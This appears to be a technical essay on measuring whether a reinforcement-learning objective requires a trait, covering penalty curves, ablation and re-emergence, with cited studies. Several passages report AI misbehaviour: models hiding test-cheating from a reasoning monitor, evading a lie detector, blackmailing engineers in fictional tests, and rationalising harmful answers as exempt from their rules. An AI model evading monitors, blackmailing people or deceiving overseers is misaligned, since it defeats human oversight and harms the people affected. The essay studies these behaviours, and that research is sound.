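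An objective can also make exploration worthwhile by giving an agent several attempts. Suppose a cautious opening in a puzzle wins 40 per cent of the time and teaches the agent nothing. An exploratory opening wins 30 per cent of the time, but if it fails, the agent has an 80 per cent chance of winning the second attempt. With only one attempt, the cautious opening is better. If the agent gets a second attempt and a win on it counts for 0.6, the exploratory opening is better, with an expected score of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.636, compared with 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.544 for the cautious one.

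In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, with up to three linked attempts at each task and the same discount of 0.6. It tried more varied approaches than a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its success rate was 11 percentage points higher on Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site. They also trained it to write reflections on its failed attempts, so the change in reward may not explain the whole improvement.

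### When the new environment changes the objective

The situations are part of the objective, so changing them can change whether the objective requires a trait. Suppose a help desk program opens the wrong account in 4 per cent of conversations. It then gives a wrong answer unless it greets the customer by name, which prompts the customer to correct the mistake. If we test the program with customers who log in first, it always opens the right account and greetings make no difference. But in the original environment, its average score would fall by 0.04 if it stopped greeting customers by name.

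To check for this, we can run the trait-free policy in the original situations and measure its reward. If it still earns the best attainable reward, the original objective doesn't require the trait, no matter how artificial the environment that produced the policy was. In CoinRun, an agent that always goes to the coin passes this check, because it also reaches the coin when the coin is at the end. So the original levels didn't require an agent to run to the end regardless of where the coin was.

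The help desk without greetings fails the check by 0.04. Greetings may still be unnecessary, because another program might avoid the mistake by asking for an order number.

Even changing how often each situation occurs can change whether the objective requires the trait. Suppose the program can't see how many orders a customer has, so "Where is my order?" looks the same whether or not it is ambiguous. Asking every time earns 0.8, and never asking earns 1 − 0.5a, where a is the share of these messages that are ambiguous. If a is 30 per cent, never asking earns 0.85 and is the best policy. If we raise a to 50 per cent to balance the data, never asking earns 0.75, so the objective requires asking.

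This problem disappears if the policy can see which situation it is in and the policy class includes every way of responding. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that a single policy can then be optimal in every level. Changing the mix of levels doesn't change which policies are optimal, as long as the same levels remain possible. It can still change the necessity gap and the near-optimal set, because the average reward then weights the levels differently.

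We also have to check that the reward is still right in the new situations. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains a reward model, a program that scores other models' answers, using answers that a language model has rewritten to differ mainly in one quality that should affect the score. Other features can also change in the rewriting, so the method adds pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie, which teaches the reward model to ignore features that shouldn't matter. But if customers value a greeting by name, labelling answers with and without one as a tie would remove that value from the objective. If a model then stopped greeting people by name, we couldn't tell from that whether the original objective required it.

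## Penalising the trait in training and measuring the lost reward

Penalising a trait in training also changes the objective, but deliberately and by a known amount. Researchers train one model on the ordinary reward and several others on

ordinary reward − λ × measured amount of the trait,

where λ (lambda) is the strength of the penalty. They then score every model on the ordinary reward alone and plot this score against the amount of the trait that remains. If the score stays level while the trait disappears, the objective probably doesn't require the trait. If the score falls, the size of the fall is an estimate of the necessity gap.

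This estimate is usually closer to the gap than the loss from ablation is, because the model can learn another way to do the task during training. For example, blocking an optimal help-desk program's questions could lower its reward to 0.70, while a program trained with a penalty for asking could learn to guess and earn 0.75.

### The help desk's penalty curve

On an ambiguous request, the help desk earns 0.3 more by asking than by guessing. If we subtract λ for each question, on top of the usual 0.2, the best program still asks about every ambiguous request as long as λ is below 0.3, and its true reward is 0.90. Once λ exceeds 0.3, the best program never asks, and its true reward drops to 0.75.

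This curve has only two points because every question is equally useful. Suppose instead that half the ambiguous requests come from customers with two open orders and half from customers with four. With two orders, a guess is right half the time, so asking is worth 0.3 more than guessing. With four, a guess is right a quarter of the time, so asking is worth 0.55 more.

| Extra penalty per question | Questions per 100 requests | True reward |
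|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 50 | 0.90 |
| Between 0.3 and 0.55 | 25 | 0.825 |
| Above 0.55 | 0 | 0.6875 |

Removing the first 25 questions lowers the reward by 0.075, and removing the other 25 lowers it by 0.1375. The penalty removes the least useful questions first, so each further reduction tends to lower the reward by more. If we extended the first part of the curve in a straight line, we would predict a reward of 0.75 for a program that never asks, which is too high. Losing half of a trait and hardly any reward is therefore only weak evidence that a model could do without the other half.

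### The penalty as the price of a constraint

We can also limit the trait and find the highest reward within that limit, which is called constrained optimisation. If we allow the original help desk at most d questions per request on average, its best reward is 0.75 + 0.3d, for d up to 0.5. The best reward therefore falls by 0.3 for each question we forbid. This rate is called the Lagrange multiplier, and it equals the penalty at which asking stops. If we allow more than 0.5 questions per request, the limit changes nothing and the multiplier is zero.

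A training program can adjust the penalty automatically. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) tested this method, among others, in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*. After each update, their program compares the average number of violations with a set limit. It raises the penalty if the average is above the limit and lowers it if the average is below.

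A moderate penalty can also put a lower limit on the necessity gap without removing the trait. At λ = 0.2, the help desk's best penalised score is 0.90 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.80. A program that never asks incurs no penalty, so its reward equals its penalised score and can't exceed 0.80. The gap is therefore at least 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. This assumes that training found the best policy under the penalty, which we can rarely be sure of.

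Varying the penalty can miss some policies. Suppose there are only three programs. One asks 50 questions per 100 requests and earns a reward of 0.90, another asks 25 and earns 0.80, and the last asks none and earns 0.75. The first has the best penalised score when λ is below 0.3, and the last has the best when λ is above 0.3. The middle program never has the best score, although it would be the best choice if we allowed at most 25 questions per 100 requests. This doesn't distort the necessity gap, which depends only on the two ends of the curve.

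### What less harmful play costs

In the survival game Craftax, an agent can easily get food by killing cows and other harmless animals, but it can also grow plants to eat. Singh and colleagues trained agents with different-sized penalties for killing these animals, then scored them all in the same version of the game, with no penalties.

| Training | Average reward | Games with at least one kill |
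|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 37.1 | 95% |
| Lightest penalty | 35.3 | 76% |
| Limit of 0.5 kills per game on average | 34.3 | 48% |
| Penalty of 10 per kill | 31.8 | 1% |
| Reward counts only in games without a kill | 30.9 | about 0% |

Agents that almost entirely gave up killing earned 5 to 6 points less reward, a drop of about 16 per cent, under all four methods compared. This agreement makes it less likely that the loss comes from one badly chosen penalty. But all the agents had the same kind of network and learning algorithm, so an agent that farmed more skilfully might lose less.

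In another version, the forbidden act was killing a hostile creature that was still far away. The agent without a penalty did this only about once in 70,000 steps, so forbidding it should have reduced the reward by almost nothing.

The measure also has to match the trait. If the trait is "kills more than one animal in a game", the average number of kills can be misleading. The agent with the lightest penalty killed more than one animal in 13.8 per cent of games. An agent whose training reward depended on killing at most one animal in each game exceeded that limit in 0.4 per cent of games, and its average reward was only about one point lower.

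MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games that Pan and colleagues published in 2023, is an older test of the same trade-off. Its labels mark which choices involve deception, killing, stealing and other harms. Pan and colleagues also trained an agent with an "artificial conscience", a classifier that predicts whether an action is harmful. During training, the agent's estimate of an action's value dropped if the classifier flagged the action.

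*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared such agents on ten of the games. Violations were scaled so that an agent acting at random has 100. The ordinary agent scored 29.67 points with 162 violations. The agent with the conscience scored 27.65 points with 106 violations, which is about 7 per cent fewer points and about a third fewer violations. It was still slightly more harmful than random play, so the result doesn't show how many points an agent would lose by avoiding harm altogether.

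Mujtaba and colleagues' own method doesn't change training. It mixes the trained agent's preferences with those of a classifier during play. With the two weighted equally, violations fell to about 100, but the score fell to 15.6 points. Much of the difference in lost score may arise because an agent trained under a penalty can learn less harmful ways to score, which an agent altered after training can't do.

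### Reasoning in one language

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model whose predecessor sometimes mixed English and Chinese while working on a problem. To discourage this, the developers added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the reasoning.

A model that writes 90 per cent of its reasoning in the target language gets a language reward of 0.9, so the reward is equivalent to a penalty on words in other languages. To measure the lost performance, the developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without this reward. Language consistency gradually got worse during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward performed comparably on mathematics and slightly worse on coding. The developers accepted the loss because the reasoning was easier to read. The experiment covers one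 model and one strength of reward, so it doesn't show how the loss changes as the reward gets stronger.

Blocking the trait in a finished model can give a different estimate of how much the trait helps than penalising it in training. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) studied QwQ-32B-Preview, which mixed languages on 77.4 per cent of mathematics problems in Chinese. Restricting the model to Chinese lowered its accuracy on those problems by 5.6 percentage points but raised its accuracy on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination.

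In another model, Li and colleagues found that mixed-language replies tended to score better than single-language replies to the same question, so reinforcement learning made mixing more common. It can do the same with any trait that correlates with higher scores. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found that more frequent switching had no significant effect on accuracy.

Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, measured how much accuracy models lose when they are trained to reason in the language of the question instead of English. They gave some models a bonus for correct answers reasoned in English, and others a bonus for correct answers reasoned in the language of the question. The models rewarded for English were more accurate by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model. The difference was much larger for some combinations of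 model and language. With gemma-3-1b-it, one of the smallest models, the advantage of English on easy mathematics problems reached 10 percentage points or more, especially for Spanish, Thai and Swahili.

Earlier studies, with little or no training in the required language, had found losses of 10 points or more, part of which may have come from lack of practice. The loss was also much larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German, so an average over languages is a poor guide to any one of them. Dobler and colleagues left out cases where a model initially used the required language in less than 2.5 per cent of its reasoning, because training would have had too little to reinforce.

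### Shorter reasoning

Training with verifiable answers tends to make a model's reasoning longer. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three small models with penalties of different strengths to find out how much of this length the models needed. One of their penalties was

penalty = β × length × share of the model's attempts at that question that are correct,

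with a minimum for questions that the model never answers correctly. This penalises long answers to easy questions most. The researchers varied β to get shorter or longer reasoning.

Accuracy often rose with length, reached a peak and then levelled off or fell. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the best penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base was right 24.7 per cent of the time and wrote about 6,600 tokens per answer. The unpenalised version was right 19.5 per cent of the time and wrote more than 12,000 tokens per answer.

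A penalty can't raise the ordinary reward of a policy that is already optimal, so the model trained without one must not have been optimal. Its extra length came from training and wasn't required by the objective. For Qwen3-1.7B, however, the unpenalised version did as well as the best penalised version or slightly better.

The lost reward also depends on how we score the answers. Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was correct. By this measure, accuracy kept rising with reasoning length even where single answers were getting worse. Longer reasoning made the right answer the most common one on more problems, but it also made individual answers vary more. Shortening the reasoning can therefore reduce the reward when the objective scores a majority vote, even if it wouldn't when the objective scores single answers.

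An average can also hide large losses on the questions that need the trait most. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a penalty only on reasoning longer than 2,048 tokens. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points on questions where the model had previously used fewer than 512 tokens, but fell by 5.9 points on those where it had used 2,048 to 4,095. We would expect this if long calculations have to pass through written text.

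### When only the detector's reading changes

The penalty acts on a detector's reading of the trait. If that reading falls to zero and the reward doesn't change, either the model can earn the reward without the trait, or it still has the trait in a form the detector misses, which is called obfuscation.

Suppose the help desk's detector counts question marks. A program can avoid the penalty by writing "Please tell me whether you mean the coat or the boots." It still gets the missing information from the customer and earns 0.90, but the detector gives it a reading of zero. If we trusted the detector, we would conclude that the necessity gap for asking is zero, when it is 0.15.

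This program is never penalised, so it outscores the program that never asks, which earns 0.75, however large λ is. Training can produce this result just by reinforcing the replies that score best, even if it isn't designed to produce deception.

The same problem has appeared in language model training. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising a model for stating an intention to cheat reduced test-cheating in coding tasks, but much of the cheating continued undetected. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes a detector that mostly tracks whether a statement is true but relies partly on irrelevant cues. Penalising a model for what this detector flags could therefore make the model more honest or just change those cues.

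### Checking that the trait has gone

The most direct remedy is to measure the trait in a second way that isn't used in training. For the help desk, people could read a random sample of conversations and mark every reply that asks the customer for missing information. They would easily notice the reworded questions. The second measure should work differently from the first, since another program that counts question marks would miss the same replies.

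Researchers also have to avoid using the second measure to choose between training runs. If they train 50 models and keep the one with the best marks, they may select the one whose questions the readers are most likely to overlook. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues raise a milder version of this concern in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Developers who fix only the faults a monitor finds may gradually favour the faults it misses, though Baker and colleagues had no evidence that this had happened.

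Another remedy is to check outcomes. Baker and colleagues measured the cheating their detector missed by also testing the finished work, with a test that had no effect on the reward. In the help desk example, no program can average more than 0.75 without information from outside the customer's first message. If a program still averages 0.90 under the penalty, it must be getting that information, whatever the detector reports.

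Light penalties reduce the pressure to evade the detector. Suppose reworded questions are less clear and lead to a correct answer only 96 per cent of the time. A reworded question then earns 0.76 and an ordinary one 0.80. If the extra penalty is below 0.04, the program earns more by asking ordinary questions, so the count of question marks stays accurate. Above 0.04, it switches to rewording, and its true reward falls to 0.88. A reward curve that drops slightly and then stays flat can therefore indicate obfuscation.

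In Baker and colleagues' experiment, a small amount of training with the penalty produced a model that was more capable than the one trained without it and cheated no more. The hidden cheating appeared later in training. To know when to stop, developers would need a reliable measure of the real behaviour, and if they had one they could penalise that behaviour instead. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may have to avoid strong penalties on the written reasoning and accept some loss of performance or higher running costs, which they call a monitorability tax.

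A light penalty is a limited test of necessity because it removes only the instances of the trait that are worth less than the penalty. We still don't know what would happen if we removed the rest. At λ = 0.03, for example, the help desk's best penalised score is 0.885, which proves a gap of at least 0.015, although the true gap is 0.15.

### When the measured cost is too high

A penalty can also make a trait look necessary when it isn't. This can happen when a good policy without the trait exists but poor optimisation keeps the penalised training from finding it.

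Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, investigated this with a simple length penalty that gives no reward to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens. With GRPO, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-7B fell as its answers became shorter. The researchers traced the loss to three problems in the training:

- Cutting off long answers made GRPO's comparisons between answers to the same question noisier.
- A limit on the size of updates often blocked learning about words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which tend to start a new line of reasoning.
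- At first, all 16 answers to nearly half of the questions earned nothing, mostly because they were too long, so the model had nothing to learn from on those questions.

After the researchers fixed these problems, the average answer shrank from 7,747 to 2,405 tokens, and accuracy was slightly higher than the original model's on all five mathematics benchmarks. On the 2024 AIME, words such as "wait" and "but" appeared about a quarter as often. The objective therefore didn't require most of the original length, although the first penalty curve had suggested that it did. With the improved training, stronger penalties still produced shorter answers but lower accuracy.

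Another experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that one training run can miss a better policy close by. They trained a different model, with 8 billion parameters, to give shorter answers, and its AIME accuracy fell from 66.4 to 63.5 per cent. They then scaled down the largest changes from this training and added only those to the original model. Accuracy rose to 66.7 per cent, and answers across the five benchmarks were still 46 per cent shorter than the original model's.

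Poor optimisation of the model without a penalty has the opposite effect. It lowers that model's reward, so the measured difference can be smaller than the true gap. We should train both models equally thoroughly and compare the penalised model with the best known policy rather than with a single unpenalised run.

The measured loss of reward can also be too high because of collateral suppression, where the penalty suppresses something else that the model needs. Suppose 10 in every 100 customers have to confirm their postcode before the help desk may answer. These customers all send clear requests, the ordinary reward subtracts nothing for the check, and an answer without it earns zero. A detector that counts question marks also penalises "What is your postcode?" At λ = 0.5, the program has stopped asking clarifying questions but still checks postcodes, and its ordinary reward is 0.75. At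 λ = 1.2, it stops checking postcodes too, and its ordinary reward falls to 0.65. We would then estimate the gap for clarifying questions at 0.25 instead of 0.15.

A detector tends to make the estimate too low if it misses some forms of the trait and can make it too high if it flags other things, and the same detector can make both errors.

Length penalties are especially likely to suppress more than their target because they treat every token alike. *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) argues that they lead models to delete essential steps along with filler. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead penalises the less useful steps. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, its model kept accuracy above 86 per cent with about 1,600 tokens per answer, while rival methods became markedly less accurate below 2,500 tokens.

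A narrower penalty usually gives better evidence about a particular trait. *DeepDive* (2025) trained a program that answers difficult questions by searching the web and penalised only redundant searches. The program made about 14 per cent fewer calls to its search tools, and its accuracy didn't fall. A penalty on every search might also have removed useful searches and lowered accuracy, and we couldn't have told from the overall drop whether the redundant searches mattered.

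## Removing the trait and training further

A penalty discourages a trait throughout training. Researchers can instead remove the trait from a finished model, train the model further on its ordinary reward and see whether the trait returns, which we call re-emergence. The usual argument from re-emergence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers removed the trait.
2. They trained the model further on the same objective.
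3. The trait returned.
4. The objective therefore selects for the trait.

If we remove the help desk's habit of asking questions and it returns with further training, that doesn't show that the objective requires it. The removal may have left most of the habit intact, or the new training examples may have contained questions to copy. Asking may also have been the closest solution to the remaining weights, even if another policy would have scored as well.

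### Pruned concepts that came back

Lo, Cohen and Barez ran an early experiment of this kind in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024). They trained small language models to label names of people, places and organisations, and ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names and other words. They pruned the top half by setting those neurons' weights to zero, then retrained the model on the same task.

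The table gives average F1 scores over three runs. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of names it finds, and a perfect score is 1. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Model and neurons pruned | Before | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
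| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT recovered in two epochs, but the retraining data labelled every place name, so it taught the concept directly. The model had also learned the whole task in three epochs the first time, so its recovery wasn't clearly faster than learning afresh.

The random-pruning baseline is hard to interpret. Pruning random neurons damaged DistilGPT2 more than pruning its place-name neurons, so the ranking may have missed the neurons most important to this model. Lo and colleagues say the model recovered more slowly after random pruning, but it had more performance to regain, and it gained more in the first two epochs than it did after place-name pruning (0.11 against 0.07).

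This objective requires a model to distinguish place names, because it scores those labels, but it doesn't require the pruned neurons. In DistilBERT, the concept moved from the last layer towards the middle, often to neurons that had already responded to related words. One neuron that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" later also responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese".

*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, specialised for mathematics or programming. Performance collapsed completely when roughly 10 per cent of neurons, those most specific to the task, were removed. Fine-tuning recovered much of the lost performance across the levels of pruning tested. A collapse after ablation therefore doesn't rule out a good model that works without those neurons.

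### Traces that survive removal

A model can appear to have lost a trait and still contain much of what it needs to relearn it. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition networks on one language, then abruptly switched them to another. After a switch from German to French, the networks had in effect lost their German. Their accuracy on it fell to 25.9 per cent, close to the 25.4 per cent they scored on scrambled input.

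The researchers trained networks on German, then on French for a long time, then on German again. In the final stage, these networks reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than networks that had learned only French. They also needed 12.8 per cent fewer steps than networks that had learned English and then French, so the advantage didn't come merely from having learned another language first. The advantage shrank most when the researchers swapped the earliest layers with those of a network that had never learned German.

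The removal had therefore been incomplete. But the French-only networks also learned German, taking 100 steps for every 86 the others took. The German training data would have produced the skill either way, and the remaining traces only made it come back sooner.

A trait can also seem to have been removed because of superficial features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) studied models that misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of misbehaviour. A few examples of good behaviour seemed to fix the problem almost at once, but the researchers found that differences in the length of the training responses largely explained this. When they evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly switch the models between misbehaving and behaving.

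### Return without selection

A trait can come back during training that never rewards it. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CATA*, removed five classes of picture, one after another, from a model that matches images with text. For each class, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on pictures from that class and recorded how the weights changed. They then shifted the original model's weights in the opposite direction.

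When they simply averaged these changes over all the classes removed so far, accuracy on the first class went as follows:

| Stage | Accuracy on the first class |
|---|---|
| Before any removal | 64% |
| After removing the first class | 0% |
| After removing the second | 0% |
| After removing the third | 0% |
| After removing the fourth | 4% |
| After removing the fifth | 16% |

The later steps targeted only other classes. Lin and colleagues attribute the recovery to conflicting updates. If removing one class lowers a weight and removing another raises it, the two changes partly cancel. Averaging also weakens each earlier change as new ones are added. When the researchers left out the conflicting parts, the first class stayed at zero.

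With another method in the same comparison, accuracy on the first class rose from 0 to 74 per cent, above the 64 per cent measured before any removal. The damaged model was probably giving most pictures the first class's label, without having regained the ability to recognise that class. By then it labelled only 0.09 per cent of all the pictures correctly. With 1,000 classes, a model that gave every picture the same label would be right about 0.1 per cent of the time.

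Ordinary fine-tuning can have a similar effect on behaviour. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on answers written by Claude to make it less likely to commit murder or smuggle out data in simulated scenarios. They then trained it on Qwen's own answers to generic instructions. Its accuracy on a science test recovered, but the effect of the safety training partly wore off.

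None of the second set of instructions concerned murder or stolen data, so the return of misbehaviour isn't evidence that the objective selected for it. But the answers came from the original Qwen, and imitating them may have moved the whole model back towards its earlier state. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed the two sets of answers from the start, the model kept its accuracy and its better behaviour.

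### The influence of the starting model

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) derives the best policy under this penalty when the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. That policy multiplies the reference model's probability for every correct reply by the same factor, e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Correct replies therefore keep their relative proportions. If 30 per cent of the reference model's correct replies are chatty, 30 per cent of the best policy's will be too.

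This matters for the second premise, because the reference may be the model from before the removal. Suppose asking and guessing earn the help desk the same average reward, and the original program asked in about 90 per cent of ambiguous cases. We reduce this to 1 per cent, then train further with a penalty for drifting from the original program. The best policy under the reward and penalty together again asks in about 90 per cent of these cases. The penalty has restored the habit, although asking earns no more reward than guessing. If we instead use the program from after the removal as the reference, the penalty keeps the rate of asking low.

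Earlier training can also affect the outcome without an explicit penalty. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models received identical fine-tuning but adopted different values depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a model first trained on documents about a charter followed it 90 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on only ambiguous examples, though small mistakes in the later training data could easily weaken this adherence. A trait that survives or returns under an ambiguous objective may therefore come from earlier training.

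### Traits under further reinforcement learning

A trait can survive one kind of further training but not another. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to show compassion for animals, and the resulting model scored 60.2 per cent on 30 English questions about animal welfare. Fine-tuning it on general helpfulness lowered the score to 35.7 per cent. When it was fine-tuned on programming instead, it scored 65.2 per cent, which was not a statistically significant change.

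Reinforcement learning reduced compassion more. On a larger set of questions in many languages, the model scored 15.4 per cent after training on helpfulness and 30.3 per cent after training on programming. Its earlier scores imply a starting level of about 44 per cent on this set, so compassion fell in both cases. The two runs used different programs to score the answers, so the subject matter may not explain the whole difference between them.

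In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) chose an objective that plainly selects for the unwanted trait. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a set of rules, including one against helping people cause serious harm, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the models trained on the rules gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of such requests, compared with 82 per cent for a model without that training. After 120 steps, the two rates were about equal.

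The researchers also trained a model on all the rules except the one against harm. It learned to give harmful answers about as slowly as the model trained on all of them, so that rule can't explain the delay. This is a useful control for any claim that training a model on a trait makes it resist losing that trait.

The behaviour also returned in a different form. The models trained on rules preceded 92 per cent of their harmful answers with reasoning that their rules didn't apply, for example because a weapon was small. The other model did this for only 34 per cent of its harmful answers. Someone who only counted harmful answers would have missed this change.

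### From selection to requirement

An objective may not require a trait even if the reward brings it back. Suppose that after the removal, the help desk program still asks a clarifying question for 1 per cent of ambiguous requests. Asking gets an average reward of 0.8, and guessing gets 0.5. If each update multiplies the probability of a reply in proportion to its average reward, it multiplies the odds of asking by 1.6. After ten updates, the program asks a question for about 53 per cent of ambiguous requests.

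Suppose that every reply that asks a question includes an apology, and no other reply does. Apologies will also rise from 1 to 53 per cent, and the reward will rise with them. But a program that asked questions without apologising would get the same reward.

Soubki and colleagues describe such changes with the Price equation, which George Price developed to study evolution. For a trait that we can read from the replies themselves, it states that

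change in the trait's average level = covariance of the trait with the factor by which each reply's probability changes.

The first update above multiplies the probability of each reply that asks by 1.59, so asking rises from 1 to 1.59 per cent. The equation holds whatever causes the probabilities to change, including conflicting updates like those in the unlearning experiment. It can therefore account for a trait's return without showing that the reward caused it. To show that the reward did, we also need to know whether replies with the trait received more reward than replies without it.

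### Controls for re-emergence

The most direct control is to give a copy of the altered model the same amount of further training on an objective where the trait doesn't affect the reward. For the help desk, we could raise the penalty for a question from 0.2 to 0.5, so that asking and guessing earn the same reward on average. If asking returns to 90 per cent with the 0.2 penalty but stays at 1 per cent with the 0.5 penalty, the reward is the likely cause. If it returns to 90 per cent with both, the reward advantage of asking doesn't explain its return.

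Random rewards can also be used to control for the effect of further training. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) compared reinforcement learning that rewarded moral behaviour with reinforcement learning that used random rewards of the same size. The moral reward made models 3.9 to 5.8 times as robust to prompts that gave them a harmful persona, while random rewards made almost no difference, so further training alone couldn't explain the gain. But random rewards don't teach the task either, so an objective that differs from the original only in how it treats the trait is a closer comparison.

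We should also train a model from scratch on data that doesn't demonstrate the trait. If this model acquires the trait under the same objective, leftovers from the removal can't fully explain the result. If only the altered model acquires it, leftovers probably do explain it. Plantinga and colleagues made a similar comparison with their French-only networks, although their German data taught the skill directly. Training large language models from scratch is expensive, so this control is easiest to run on small ones.

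Both comparisons need several seeds, because a single run may recover the trait by chance. Plantinga and colleagues trained at least three networks for each condition and estimated the saving over French-only networks at 12.3 to 16.2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. We should repeat the removal as well as the retraining, since one removal may be shallower than another.

Finally, we need to record the trait and the reward throughout training. If the reward recovers fully before the trait returns, the model at that point performs well without the trait, so the trait's later return can't show that the objective requires it. We would miss this counterexample if we measured only the final model.

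Rewards and traits do change separately in practice. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a small language model during 20 steps of training on mathematics. Training generally strengthened the features that were initially associated with correct answers and weakened those associated with wrong ones. These changes levelled off after three to five steps, but accuracy kept improving, so the later gains must have come from something else.

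### When the trait stays away

If the reward fully recovers while the trait stays away, that is strong evidence that the objective doesn't require the trait. Suppose a help desk that can look up past orders has always asked customers questions instead, earning a reward of 0.90. When we remove the questions, its reward falls to 0.75. With further training, it learns to look up the orders instead of asking, and its reward rises to 0.99. If the best possible reward is 1, the necessity gap for asking is at most 0.01.

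Recovering only the old reward of 0.90 would be weaker evidence, because there could still be a gap of up to 0.10. We also have to check that the trait is absent, with a measure we didn't use to remove it.

If the reward stays low, the result is ambiguous. A program that never asks and never looks anything up remains at 0.75 whether the objective requires asking or lookups would work just as well, because training can't reinforce replies that the program never samples. Gandhi and colleagues saw a model get stuck in a similar way. After they trained Qwen on examples with empty reasoning, it stopped using reinforcement learning to explore habits such as checking its work, although the ordinary Qwen had used them to improve.

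To find out whether training is stuck, we can show the program a few examples of looking up an order and then continue training. If its reward recovers and it still doesn't ask, asking wasn't necessary. If examples of asking restore the reward instead, asking helps, but there may be another solution we haven't tried.

Developers already draw conclusions from removed traits that don't return during further training. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed engineers in fictional tests, and Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered in *Teaching Claude Why* whether later training had accidentally encouraged this. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Such improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, during which alignment improved further. The researchers concluded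 that reinforcement learning wasn't the source of the problem.

This is reasonable evidence about the training Khursheed and colleagues used. But they describe it as reinforcement learning for harmlessness, which may have discouraged blackmail. Training only on other skills could have a different effect. Anthropic says that in a separate project on automated alignment research, it did not test whether the improvements would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

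A trait may also take a long time to return. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that chooses between finishing a task and obeying a rule according to how often each has been rewarded. Suppose the agent starts with a count of one for each and then earns 98 rewards for obeying, so it obeys 99 per cent of the time. If later training rewards only finishing the task, the agent needs 98 of those rewards before it breaks the rule half the time. If it had earned 998 rewards for obeying, it would need 998 for finishing the task.

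In the first case, the agent already breaks the rule 10 per cent of the time after ten rewards for finishing the task, so small changes can appear long before the usual behaviour reverses. Real networks don't keep explicit counts, and Brennan and colleagues find that limited memory makes reversal easier. To judge how long to wait, we can train another copy on an objective that openly rewards the trait. If the trait takes 500 steps to return in that copy, we learn very little from its absence after 100 steps on the original objective.
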